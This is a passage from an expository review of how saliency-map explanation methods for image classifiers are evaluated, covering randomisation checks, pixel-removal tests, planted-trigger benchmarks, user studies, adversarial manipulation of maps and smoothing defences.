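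In deep networks, Guided Backpropagation produces a near-copy of the input. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue mathematically that the method partly recovers the image and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decision.

Sixt and colleagues found that several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation also fail, for a different reason. Some versions pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every signal into a multiple of the same pattern. The last layer can then change the strength of the map but not what it highlights. In their experiments, maps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen class were almost identical. DeepLIFT passed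 because it lets positive and negative scores affect each other on the way back.

### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector on their photographs. It marks abrupt changes in brightness and uses neither a trained network nor training data. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. A map that only traces edges still outlines a bird in a photograph, so a viewer who expects the classifier to use the bird may take the map as confirmation.

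A very small convolutional network shows where such edges can come from. It slides one 3 by 3 filter w across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The slope of its output l for the pixel at row i and column j is

∂l/∂x(i, j) = Σ_k Σ_m a(i + k, j + m) × w(k, m)

where k and m each run over -1, 0 and 1, and a is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area, all nine nearby positions are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same slope. Near an edge, some positions are active and others are not, and the slope differs. The edges therefore show up even if the filter is random.

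This derivation concerns the plain gradient, which passes the tests on deep networks, so a saliency map can look like an edge detector's output and still depend on what the network learned. A classifier may well rely on edges. The comparison shows that viewers can't tell by eye whether a map depends on the network at all.

### Noisy maps and surviving activations

Researchers soon began using the similarity scores to rank methods, assuming that a bigger change means a better method. Binder, Weber and colleagues argue that this is a mistake in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They compared the weight test with a removal test, which blurs the highest-scoring patches of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. On three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse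 than the gradient methods in the weight test but substantially better in the removal test.

One cause is that SSIM favours noisy maps. It contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in two matching patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is zero, which makes the factor very small. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, so some of their good result may have nothing to do with the weights.

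The other cause is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. For example, two equally large groups of units might feed into a unit with random weights, with one group at least five times as active as the other. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more, according to the formula of Binder and colleagues.

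The two-unit network is an extreme case, because its two inputs get the same score whatever the output weights p and q are. Both hidden units add x1 and x2 with equal weights, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (p + q, p + q). A map that scored one input higher than the other after randomisation would be wrong.

Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because their skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the logits remained significantly correlated with the original ones. A faithful saliency map should therefore also stay partly the same.

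Five of the group's six members helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they have a stake in the outcome, but anyone can check their point about noise from the formula. They accept that explanations should depend on the weights. They advise using the test only to see whether a map changes, not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They suggest that randomising from the bottom up might work better, since it destroys the strongly active features first.

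### The choice of task

Accurate maps for a trained and an untrained network may also be similar because of the images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so both networks are likely to respond mainly to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them, in this case the espresso, determined the label.

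On these tasks, the Guided Backpropagation maps for trained networks highlighted the object that determined the label, while the maps for untrained networks did not single it out. The plain gradient did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backpropagation.

Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, and it does not overturn the findings of Sixt and colleagues. They compared trained networks with entirely random ones, whereas the clearest failure of Guided Backpropagation appears when only the last layer is random. A method that depends on the early layers and ignores the last one would produce both results.

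### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. The first, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), randomises the layers from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. This reduced the advantage of the gradient methods. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

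Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It sorts a map's scores into bins, calculates the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins, and measures the relative rise once all the weights are random:

score = (ξ(random) - ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

This version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient, the reverse of the original result. It cannot detect changes in where the scores lie, because a histogram does not record position. If randomisation moved every highlight to a different pixel without changing its value, the method would score zero.

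Hedström and colleagues included a method that assigns random scores, which should rank last. It usually ranked lower in the revised tests than in the original, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation ranked below it. They also rated each test's consistency under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original and both revisions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, with the revisions usually but not always scoring higher.

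### What a pass and a failure establish

Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested produced maps that changed at least somewhat with the weights, so all of them, including Guided Backpropagation, pass if any change is enough. Anyone reporting a failure therefore has to name the layers involved. If a map stays the same when the last layer is randomised and the logits change, it cannot help an engineer find a fault in that layer or explain why the network chose one class over another. It may still be useful for other purposes. Sixt and colleagues suggest that a map of simple local features may be enough for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

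Passing the test shows only that the weights affect the map. Reversing the sign of every gradient score would leave the correlation between the trained and randomised maps unchanged, so the reversed method would pass whenever the gradient does. But where raising a pixel's value increases the logit, the reversed score would indicate a decrease.

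## Testing whether the marked inputs matter to the prediction

A map with every sign reversed can pass a randomisation test, but it should fail a test that removes the pixels it marks and runs the network again. If a map is faithful, removing its highest-scoring pixels should lower the class score quickly, and removing its lowest-scoring pixels should hardly change it. Ancona and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared two maps for a handwritten zero. Much of the later debate is about what should replace the removed pixels, since this choice can change which method performs best.

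### Deletion and insertion curves

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, used a common version of the deletion test:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores, highest first.
2. Set the top-ranked pixels to black, a few at a time, and run the network after each step.
3. Plot the probability of the class against the share of pixels removed.
4. Measure the area under the curve. A small area means that the probability fell early, which counts in the map's favour.

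Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. The probability should rise early, so a larger area under its curve is better.

For the two-unit network at (1, 1), deletion sets one input to zero and then the other. If x1 goes first, the output goes from 1 to f(0, 1) = 1 and then to 0. Insertion starts from (0, 0) and restores the inputs one at a time, giving outputs of 0, 1 and 1. The order of the inputs doesn't change the outputs in either test, so a map that credits only x1 gets the same result as one that credits only x2. Deleting one input has no effect while the other is present, although inserting either one alone is enough to raise the output to 1.

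The replacement value also affects the result. Replacing x1 with -2 instead of 0 makes the sum -1, and the two-unit network's output falls from 1 to 0. In the one-hidden-unit network of Shrikumar and colleagues, the same replacement lowers the output from 1 to -1. The two networks give the same output whenever no input is negative, so if the training data contained only such inputs, the difference comes from behaviour that the data did not determine. A similar problem arises with photographs. Blacking out thousands of pixels may lower the predicted probability because it makes the picture strange, not because those pixels were important.

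### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these two causes by retraining the network on damaged images. They called the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They trained a ResNet-50 and computed a map for every training and test image. In each image they replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the mean colour. They then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the damaged training images and measured its accuracy on the damaged test images. Because the new network was trained on images with such gaps, a fall in accuracy should mean that useful information was removed.

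They did this for 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets: ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They also built versions that kept only the top-ranked pixels, but these distinguished poorly between methods. In total, they made 540 modified datasets and trained a network five times on each.

Removing 90% of ImageNet pixels at random reduced accuracy from 76.68% to 63.53% when the network was retrained on the damaged images. Without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed to classify the images, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on images damaged in this way.

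The table gives the accuracy after retraining with 90% of pixels removed. Lower figures are better for the method.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
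| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

The three basic methods all did worse than a random ranking here. They were usually worse when less was removed too, although Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random on Birdsnap with 10% removed (58.47% against 60.11%).

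The methods failed partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores, which puts strongly negative pixels last even though these may affect the output as much as strongly positive ones. Ranking by squared scores, which gives the same order as ranking by absolute values, made all three methods slightly better than random. The poor result for the gradient therefore does not apply directly to the maps of Simonyan and colleagues, who used absolute values.

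Ordinary SmoothGrad, averaged over 15 noisy copies, did not help. On Food 101 it left an accuracy of 83.14%, against 78.36% for a single gradient. The two successful methods combine the slopes g_k from the noisy copies differently:

SmoothGrad-Squared = (1/n) × Σ_k g_k²

VarGrad = (1/n) × Σ_k g_k² - ((1/n) × Σ_k g_k)²

A slope of 1 in one copy and -1 in another cancel out in ordinary SmoothGrad but add up in these two formulas. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the picture. They did not determine why.

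### The retrained network is a different network

ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues accept that the two networks differ, but argue that if the new network's accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original.

They checked the test on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label. Each data point is

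x = a × z/10 + d × η + ε/10

The label records whether z is positive. The vector a is zero except in its first four entries, η is noise that all the features share, and ε is separate noise for each feature. Hooker and colleagues then used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. Removing these features soon lowered the accuracy of a linear model that was not retrained, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They took this as evidence that only ROAR, the method with retraining, reveals a bad ranking.

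The formula supports a different reading, in which the original model did use the 12 features. All the features share the noise η, so a least-squares model will generally assign nonzero weights to these 12, which lets it subtract the noise from the other four. ROAR correctly identifies which features carry information about the label, but the test without retraining is closer to measuring what this model relied on.

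Redundancy causes a related problem. If two features carry the same information, removing one doesn't reduce a retrained network's accuracy. For example, if x1 and x2 were equal in every training example, a new network could compute the two-unit network's output from x2 alone, and x1 would seem unimportant. Hooker and colleagues test several levels of removal in the hope that a sudden drop in accuracy will show when a whole redundant set has been removed. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are highly redundant, as the 63.53% result suggests.

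### Masks that give away the class

The shape of the removed area can reveal the correct class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the test removes it. A retrained network can still predict the side from the position of the gap, so the test gives the map a low score.

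On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a network trained only on one method's masks, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy. With the full images, accuracy was about 85%.

Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x' the image after replacement. Then

I(x'; C) = I(x'; C | M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C | x')

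The left-hand side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. I(M; C) is the class information in the shape of the mask. The last term is the class information the mask would add to the damaged image. If the gaps are plainly visible, this term is zero and nothing offsets I(M; C).

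Rong and colleagues therefore tried to hide the gaps. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

ROAD's replacement made the results much less dependent on the settings. With a fixed replacement colour and retraining, removing the top pixels first gave a ranking of eight methods that was unrelated to the ranking from removing the bottom pixels first (a rank correlation of -0.01). With ROAD's replacement, the correlation was 0.61. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, the one with SmoothGrad had been worst under one removal order and best under the other, but with ROAD's replacement it was best under both.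 This conflicts with SmoothGrad's poor results in ROAR.

Retraining also made less difference. The rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. These correlations show that the test is more consistent, but versions of a test can agree and still share a bias.

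### Blurred maps get better scores

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias in both ROAR and ROAD. Their argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If a program blurs a saliency map without using the network, the blurred map cannot contain more information about the network than the original.

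Yet blurring the maps usually improved the score. Song and colleagues made 81 comparisons between plain and processed maps, covering three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Gaussian blur lowered the average accuracy in 76 comparisons under ROAR and 78 under ROAD. A filter that replaces each value in the map with the largest one nearby lowered it in 74 and 76, respectively. Some differences were small, and results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

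A map can also provably improve its score while losing all its information about the network. Suppose an image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is the value of pixel 1. The map is either (2, 1) or (1, 2), depending on the network, so removing the top-ranked pixel removes all information about the label for one network and none for the other. If we replace both scores with their sum and subtract a little from the second, the map becomes (3, just under 3) for both networks. The test then always removes pixel 1, which leaves no information about the label, so the score is perfect.

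The shape of the removed area matters in photographs too. On a set of bird pictures, a retrained network reached 70.99% accuracy when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28.15% when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither mask depends on the network. A compact gap removes more information because the neighbours of a missing pixel are missing as well. This may help explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, whose masks tend to remove whole objects.

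Blurring a map does not necessarily make it less faithful. The theorem limits the total information in a map, but blurring may make that information easier to use by averaging out noise in the individual scores. The experiments do show, though, that a better ROAR or ROAD score does not prove that a map contains more information about the network. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurred the maps are alongside their scores.

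### Replacing pixels with adversarial ones

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, replace the pixels with values chosen to mislead the network. Their test, adversarial information masking, first makes an altered copy of the whole input by taking ten steps that each aim to increase the network's error. The limit on the size of the change is just large enough to bring accuracy down to about chance when the whole input is replaced. The test then copies only the selected pixels from the altered version into the original. Its main score compares two orders of replacement:

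score = average over k of [Acc(bottom k% replaced) - Acc(top k% replaced)] / [Acc(original) - Acc(all replaced)]

Acc is the network's accuracy. A random map should score zero, because its top and bottom pixels are equally arbitrary, so scoring random maps tests the replacement method itself. On images, random maps scored 0.000 with AIM, -0.001 when zeros replaced the pixels and 0.022 with ROAD-style interpolation, so zeros also passed this test. AIM's advantage over zeros was clearer for time windows in recordings of brain activity, where random maps scored 0.126 with zeros and 0.003 with AIM.

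Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the explanation methods ranked in the same order when the top features were removed first as when the bottom features were. AIM gave the highest agreement between the two rankings in 30 of 48 settings, interpolation in 10 and zeros in 8. On ImageNet, though, interpolation did better than AIM for all three networks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82 against 0.49 to 0.61.

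The choice of replacement can reverse the result of the test. For networks that classify sounds from spectrograms, the signed gradient scored 0.657 under interpolation, the highest of any method, but only 0.003 under AIM, hardly better than a random map.

AIM is also biased towards maps that rank pixels by absolute gradient, and on the spectrograms these maps did score best. AIM moves each pixel in the direction that increases the error, so to a first approximation the damage from replacing a pixel is proportional to its absolute gradient. This makes AIM closer to a test of sensitivity than of attribution.

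### A breast MRI classifier

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) shows how much these settings can matter in a medical task. The study tested seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. A vision transformer cuts each image into patches and uses attention weights to control how much information passes between them. The dataset had 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing.

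They ran the deletion test with four kinds of replacement. Three set a patch's brightness to an extreme black, an extreme white or the lowest value in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, removed the patch from the network's calculations. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for three of the methods and a random ranking; lower values are better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that keeps the gradient at each position instead of averaging it.

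| Method | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is clearly better than random when tested with attention masking, but it looks no better than chance with black patches, where even the best method is only 0.009 ahead of random. Black patches probably damage the prediction wherever they fall, which hides the differences between maps.

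Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swapped ranks depending on the replacement used, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence for a real reversal is weak. With attention masking, they tied on deletion. Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), and Gradient Attention Rollout did better when only the first 30% of deletions counted (0.110 against 0.117).

Some maps explain one class, while others show only where the network attended. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, so much of its advantage had come from being class-specific. The network classified only 57% of test scans correctly, and the study covers one task and one architecture, so the ranking may not carry over to other models. Attention masking also works only on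 networks that process patches using attention.

### Planted triggers

Another approach is to build a network for which the right answer is known in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted triggers in an image classifier by altering a few of its training images. For example, they pasted a smiley emoji into some pictures and labelled them "bullfrog". After training, adding the emoji to a new picture made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. A faithful map for such a picture should mark the emoji. (Finding the altered training images is a separate task, for methods that trace a prediction to training examples.)

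The saliency tests used four triggers of this type, with success rates from 92.0% to 98.0%. Each was a 64-by-64-pixel patch in a 224-by-224-pixel image, about 8% of the area. Casper and colleagues had altered one in 3,000 training images for each trigger. They varied the patches' colours and blurred their borders so that the network would not simply learn to detect sharp edges.

One study ran 16 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, using 100 images that contained a trigger patch. It scored each map by its correlation with a reference image that was 1 at every pixel of the patch and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, it also scored an edge detector.

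Only occlusion, the old method of covering part of the image and rerunning the network, consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods beat it modestly on average. The remaining ten, including Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation, did not beat it on average.

This is stronger evidence than a removal test in one respect, because the success rates show that the patch controls the prediction. They do not show which pixels of the patch the network uses. If the network recognises the emoji by its mouth, a map that marks only the mouth is faithful but scores low. The measure therefore favours methods that mark solid areas, such as occlusion. Casper and colleagues add that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large features and sets of features. In the two-unit network at (1, 1), occlusion would score both inputs zero.

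The test is also easier for saliency maps than real debugging, because it supplies images that contain the trigger. An engineer who did not know about the emoji would have no such images, and a map of a photograph without the emoji could not reveal it. Planted triggers also tend to create strong associations, so they may be easier to find than the faults of real models.

### What users learn from the maps

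Researchers can also judge a map by whether it helps people predict when the network will be right. Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME in an experiment with 166 participants, mostly graduates in information technology. Each participant saw maps from only one method, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In each of 12 rounds, participants looked at three images of one class with their maps and estimated how often the network classified that class correctly. They then predicted which of six other images the network would classify correctly.

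Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, but performance did. The Grad-CAM group's estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, and the error was 2.2 points larger with Guided Backpropagation and 3.2 points larger with LIME. When predicting individual images, the Grad-CAM group was wrong 37% of the time. This was significantly less often than the LIME group, but the difference from the Guided Backpropagation group was not significant. Every group saw maps, so the experiment cannot show whether any method helped more than looking at the images alone.

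A different method, Guided Backpropagation, did best on the mathematical metrics, with the best value on four of the seven. Grad-CAM was best on two. Results conflicted even between deletion and insertion, as Guided Backpropagation had the best deletion score (0.069, against 0.127 for Grad-CAM) but the worst insertion score (0.850 against 0.901).

Kares and colleagues also tested whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps scored better on the metrics. Of the 21 combinations of metric and method, 12 showed a significant association, but in seven of these, better scores went with worse estimates. For example, better deletion scores went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, while better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME. With only 12 classes, a few unusual ones could have produced some of these associations. The results give little support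 to the idea that such metrics could replace user studies.

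## Saliency maps that mislead: altered images and an impossibility theorem

The tests described so far use images that nobody altered to deceive the saliency map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The network's output stayed almost the same, but its saliency map took whatever form the researchers chose. One map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

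### Choosing the map in advance

The attack starts from an image x and a target map t, usually the map of a different photograph. It then searches for an altered image x' that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖h(x') - t‖² + γ × ‖g(x') - g(x)‖²

Here h is the saliency map and g is the network's list of class outputs. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and γ sets the balance. The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. No term limits the change to the image, but the search starts at x and in practice stays close to it.

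To move a gradient map towards a target, the search uses the rate at which the gradient changes with the image. In a ReLU network this rate is zero almost everywhere, so it gives the search no direction. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU during the search with softplus, the smooth substitute described earlier, whose parameter β sets how sharply it bends. They tested the finished image on the original network.

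They attacked six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and Pattern Attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns before backpropagating. For each method they altered 100 ImageNet photographs shown to the classifier VGG-16. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the list of outputs was about 0.001. The new maps closely resembled their targets by three measures of similarity. Three other networks gave comparable results.

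Completeness did not protect Integrated Gradients, because the attack can move credit from one pixel to another while the total stays almost the same.

Only someone with access to the network's weights can carry out this attack. An applicant with that access could, for example, make a lawful refusal look as if it were based on a forbidden feature.

### Kinks and curvature

The two-unit network shows how a small change in the input can have such a large effect on a map. At (0.51, 0.51) the inputs sum to 1.02, the output is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0). At (0.49, 0.49) they sum to 0.98, the output is 0.98 and the gradient is (1, 1). The outputs differ by only 0.02, but the map scores both inputs 0 at the first point and 1 at the second.

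In other networks, the gradient can change while the output stays exactly the same. A ReLU network can compute the larger of two non-negative inputs as x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2). At (0.51, 0.50), its output is 0.51 and its gradient is (1, 0). At (0.50, 0.51), the output is still 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the attribution shifts entirely from x1 to x2.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. For a function that returns the larger of its two inputs, this surface is an L-shaped line, and the gradient turns by 90 degrees at the corner. An attacker has far more freedom with an image, because a picture of 150,528 numbers can still be changed in 150,527 independent directions when one output is held fixed, and a deep network has many kinks.

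For networks that use softplus, they proved a limit on how far the gradient can turn:

‖n(p) - n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q) ≤ β × C × d(p, q)

Here p and q are nearby inputs with the same output, and n is the gradient scaled to length 1. The largest curvature of the surface near them is λ, the distance between them along the surface is d(p, q), and C depends on the weights. Two images can look alike and still be far apart along a strongly curved surface. As β grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and the bound goes to infinity.

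The theorem covers only the plain gradient. It shows that low curvature rules out large changes to the map, but high curvature does not guarantee that an attacker can find one.

### Smoothing the ReLU

One remedy is to use the original network for predictions but compute the map on a copy that uses softplus with β around 1. With this smoothing, Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original maps from manipulated images for all the methods they considered. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, but such attacks were much less successful.

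In the two-unit network, softplus with β = 10 gives a map of (0.45, 0.45) at (0.51, 0.51) and (0.55, 0.55) at (0.49, 0.49), so the jump nearly disappears. With β = 1, both maps are (0.23, 0.23). However, the smoothed map accurately describes a slightly different function. At (1, 1), where the real network is flat and outputs 1, the smoothed copy with β = 1 has a map of (0.15, 0.15) and outputs 0.81.

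This remedy is closely related to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The averaging turns the ReLU's abrupt change of slope into a gradual one. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a single unit and a suitable noise distribution, the averaged slope is exactly the slope of softplus. Softplus needs only one pass through the network, rather than one for each noisy copy.

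Smoothing may also make maps more faithful by some measures. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced ReLU and max-pooling with smooth versions. The maps became more stable and improved on "infidelity", which measures how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the input.

### Training networks to have stable maps

Developers can instead reduce the curvature during training, so that the map and the prediction come from the same network. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) combined three methods: weight decay (which keeps the weights small), softplus in place of the ReLU, and a penalty on the second derivatives of the output. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and compared each map with the map of a slightly noisy copy of the image. The average correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for the plain gradient and from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated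 Gradients.

Guided Backpropagation scored 0.78 without any special training, and layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.91. Some versions of both methods produce maps that depend little on a network's last layer, so a stable map can still be a poor explanation.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared seven ways of training a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, which contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For each image, they searched for the small change that turned the gradient map furthest while keeping the output similar. They scored the turn on a scale from 0, for no change in direction, to 2, for a complete reversal.

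| Training | Accuracy | Worst-case change in map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Smooth activation swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

Adversarial training uses inputs altered to increase the network's error, and sharpness-aware minimisation alters the weights for the same purpose. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Large steps tend to move them out of narrow valleys, where a small change would sharply increase the error. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that the flatter regions where training then settles also have lower curvature with respect to the inputs. The large learning rate barely slowed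 training, while the penalty made it about four times slower.

An accuracy of 10% is chance level for ten classes. Computing saliency maps on a smoothed copy of a trained network is therefore risky, because the copy may no longer be able to do the task. Its map may be perfectly stable and still reveal nothing about the original network. The risk depends on the network and on how strongly it is smoothed.

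The gains often did not carry over to maps made from a vision transformer's attention weights. These weights must sum to 1, and a large learning rate tends to concentrate them on a few patches. A small change to the image can then shift most of the weight to other patches.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training made gradient maps sparser and more stable under noise, but also made them change more relative to the change in the logits. On Fashion MNIST, this relative change (lower is better) rose from 11.03 with ordinary training to 13.12 with adversarial training. Blurring the values inside an early layer during training reduced it to 11.77.

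On Imagenette, accuracy fell from 96.3% with ordinary training to 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% with both adversarial training and blurring. Yet the 65 graduate students who rated the maps trusted predictions more when they saw maps from the networks with blurring, which scored 3.14 out of 5 against 2.02 for ordinary networks. These ratings measure how plausible the maps seemed to the students.

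### Whether a changed map is a wrong map

Both maps in the two-unit example describe the slope correctly. At (0.51, 0.51) a tiny change in either input has no effect, and at (0.49, 0.49) the output changes by as much as the input. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues that a faithful explanation should reflect such a jump in slope, and that we should demand stable scores only when the model is stable. On this view, a manipulated gradient map is still correct, because the slopes at the altered image do form the chosen picture. This defence does not generally apply to Guided Backpropagation or layer-wise relevance propagation, because their scores are not slopes.

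The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the gradient is exact for infinitesimal changes to individual pixels but only approximate for larger ones. This is a problem because people rarely ask about such tiny changes. For example, at (0.51, 0.51) the map is (0, 0), yet setting x1 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.51.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) constructs a function of two inputs, a and b, whose gradient can mislead. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so b seems not to matter. But raising b to 12.1 changes the gradient to (0, 1), and raising it to 15.9 increases the output to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very wide region gives about (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, which describes the overall trend much better.

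A doctor who asks which part of a scan led to a diagnosis wants to know how visible changes to the scan would affect the diagnosis. If an invisible change can substantially alter the saliency map, the doctor can't learn this from the map, even if every gradient in it is correct.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that stability tests often count a weakness of the network against the attribution method. They propose comparing maps only between images that are close together and have similar logits. Unlike older measures, this one ranked the methods in the same order whether the network was well or badly trained. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, meaning its scores were the worst at predicting the effect of removing sets of pixels.

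Even when two images have similar logits, a difference between their saliency maps may come from the network rather than the attribution method. In the example of a function that returns the larger of two inputs, the output was identical at both points, yet the gradient switched from one input to the other. Some of the comparison images were also allowed to differ by up to 5 in the logit, so the network may have treated them differently.

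### What a user can infer from a score

Scores can also mislead when the input is unaltered. An applicant whose income gets a positive score may conclude that a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that such conclusions can be no better than guesses if the scores come from Integrated Gradients, SHAP or any other method that is both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

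They treat the user's question as a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about what happens when one feature moves by up to a distance δ from its present value, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". The user sees only the scores and has some rule, possibly a random one, for choosing between the hypotheses. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

- A is the lowest probability of choosing the first hypothesis, over all models for which it is true.
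- B is the lowest probability of choosing the second hypothesis, over all models for which it is true.

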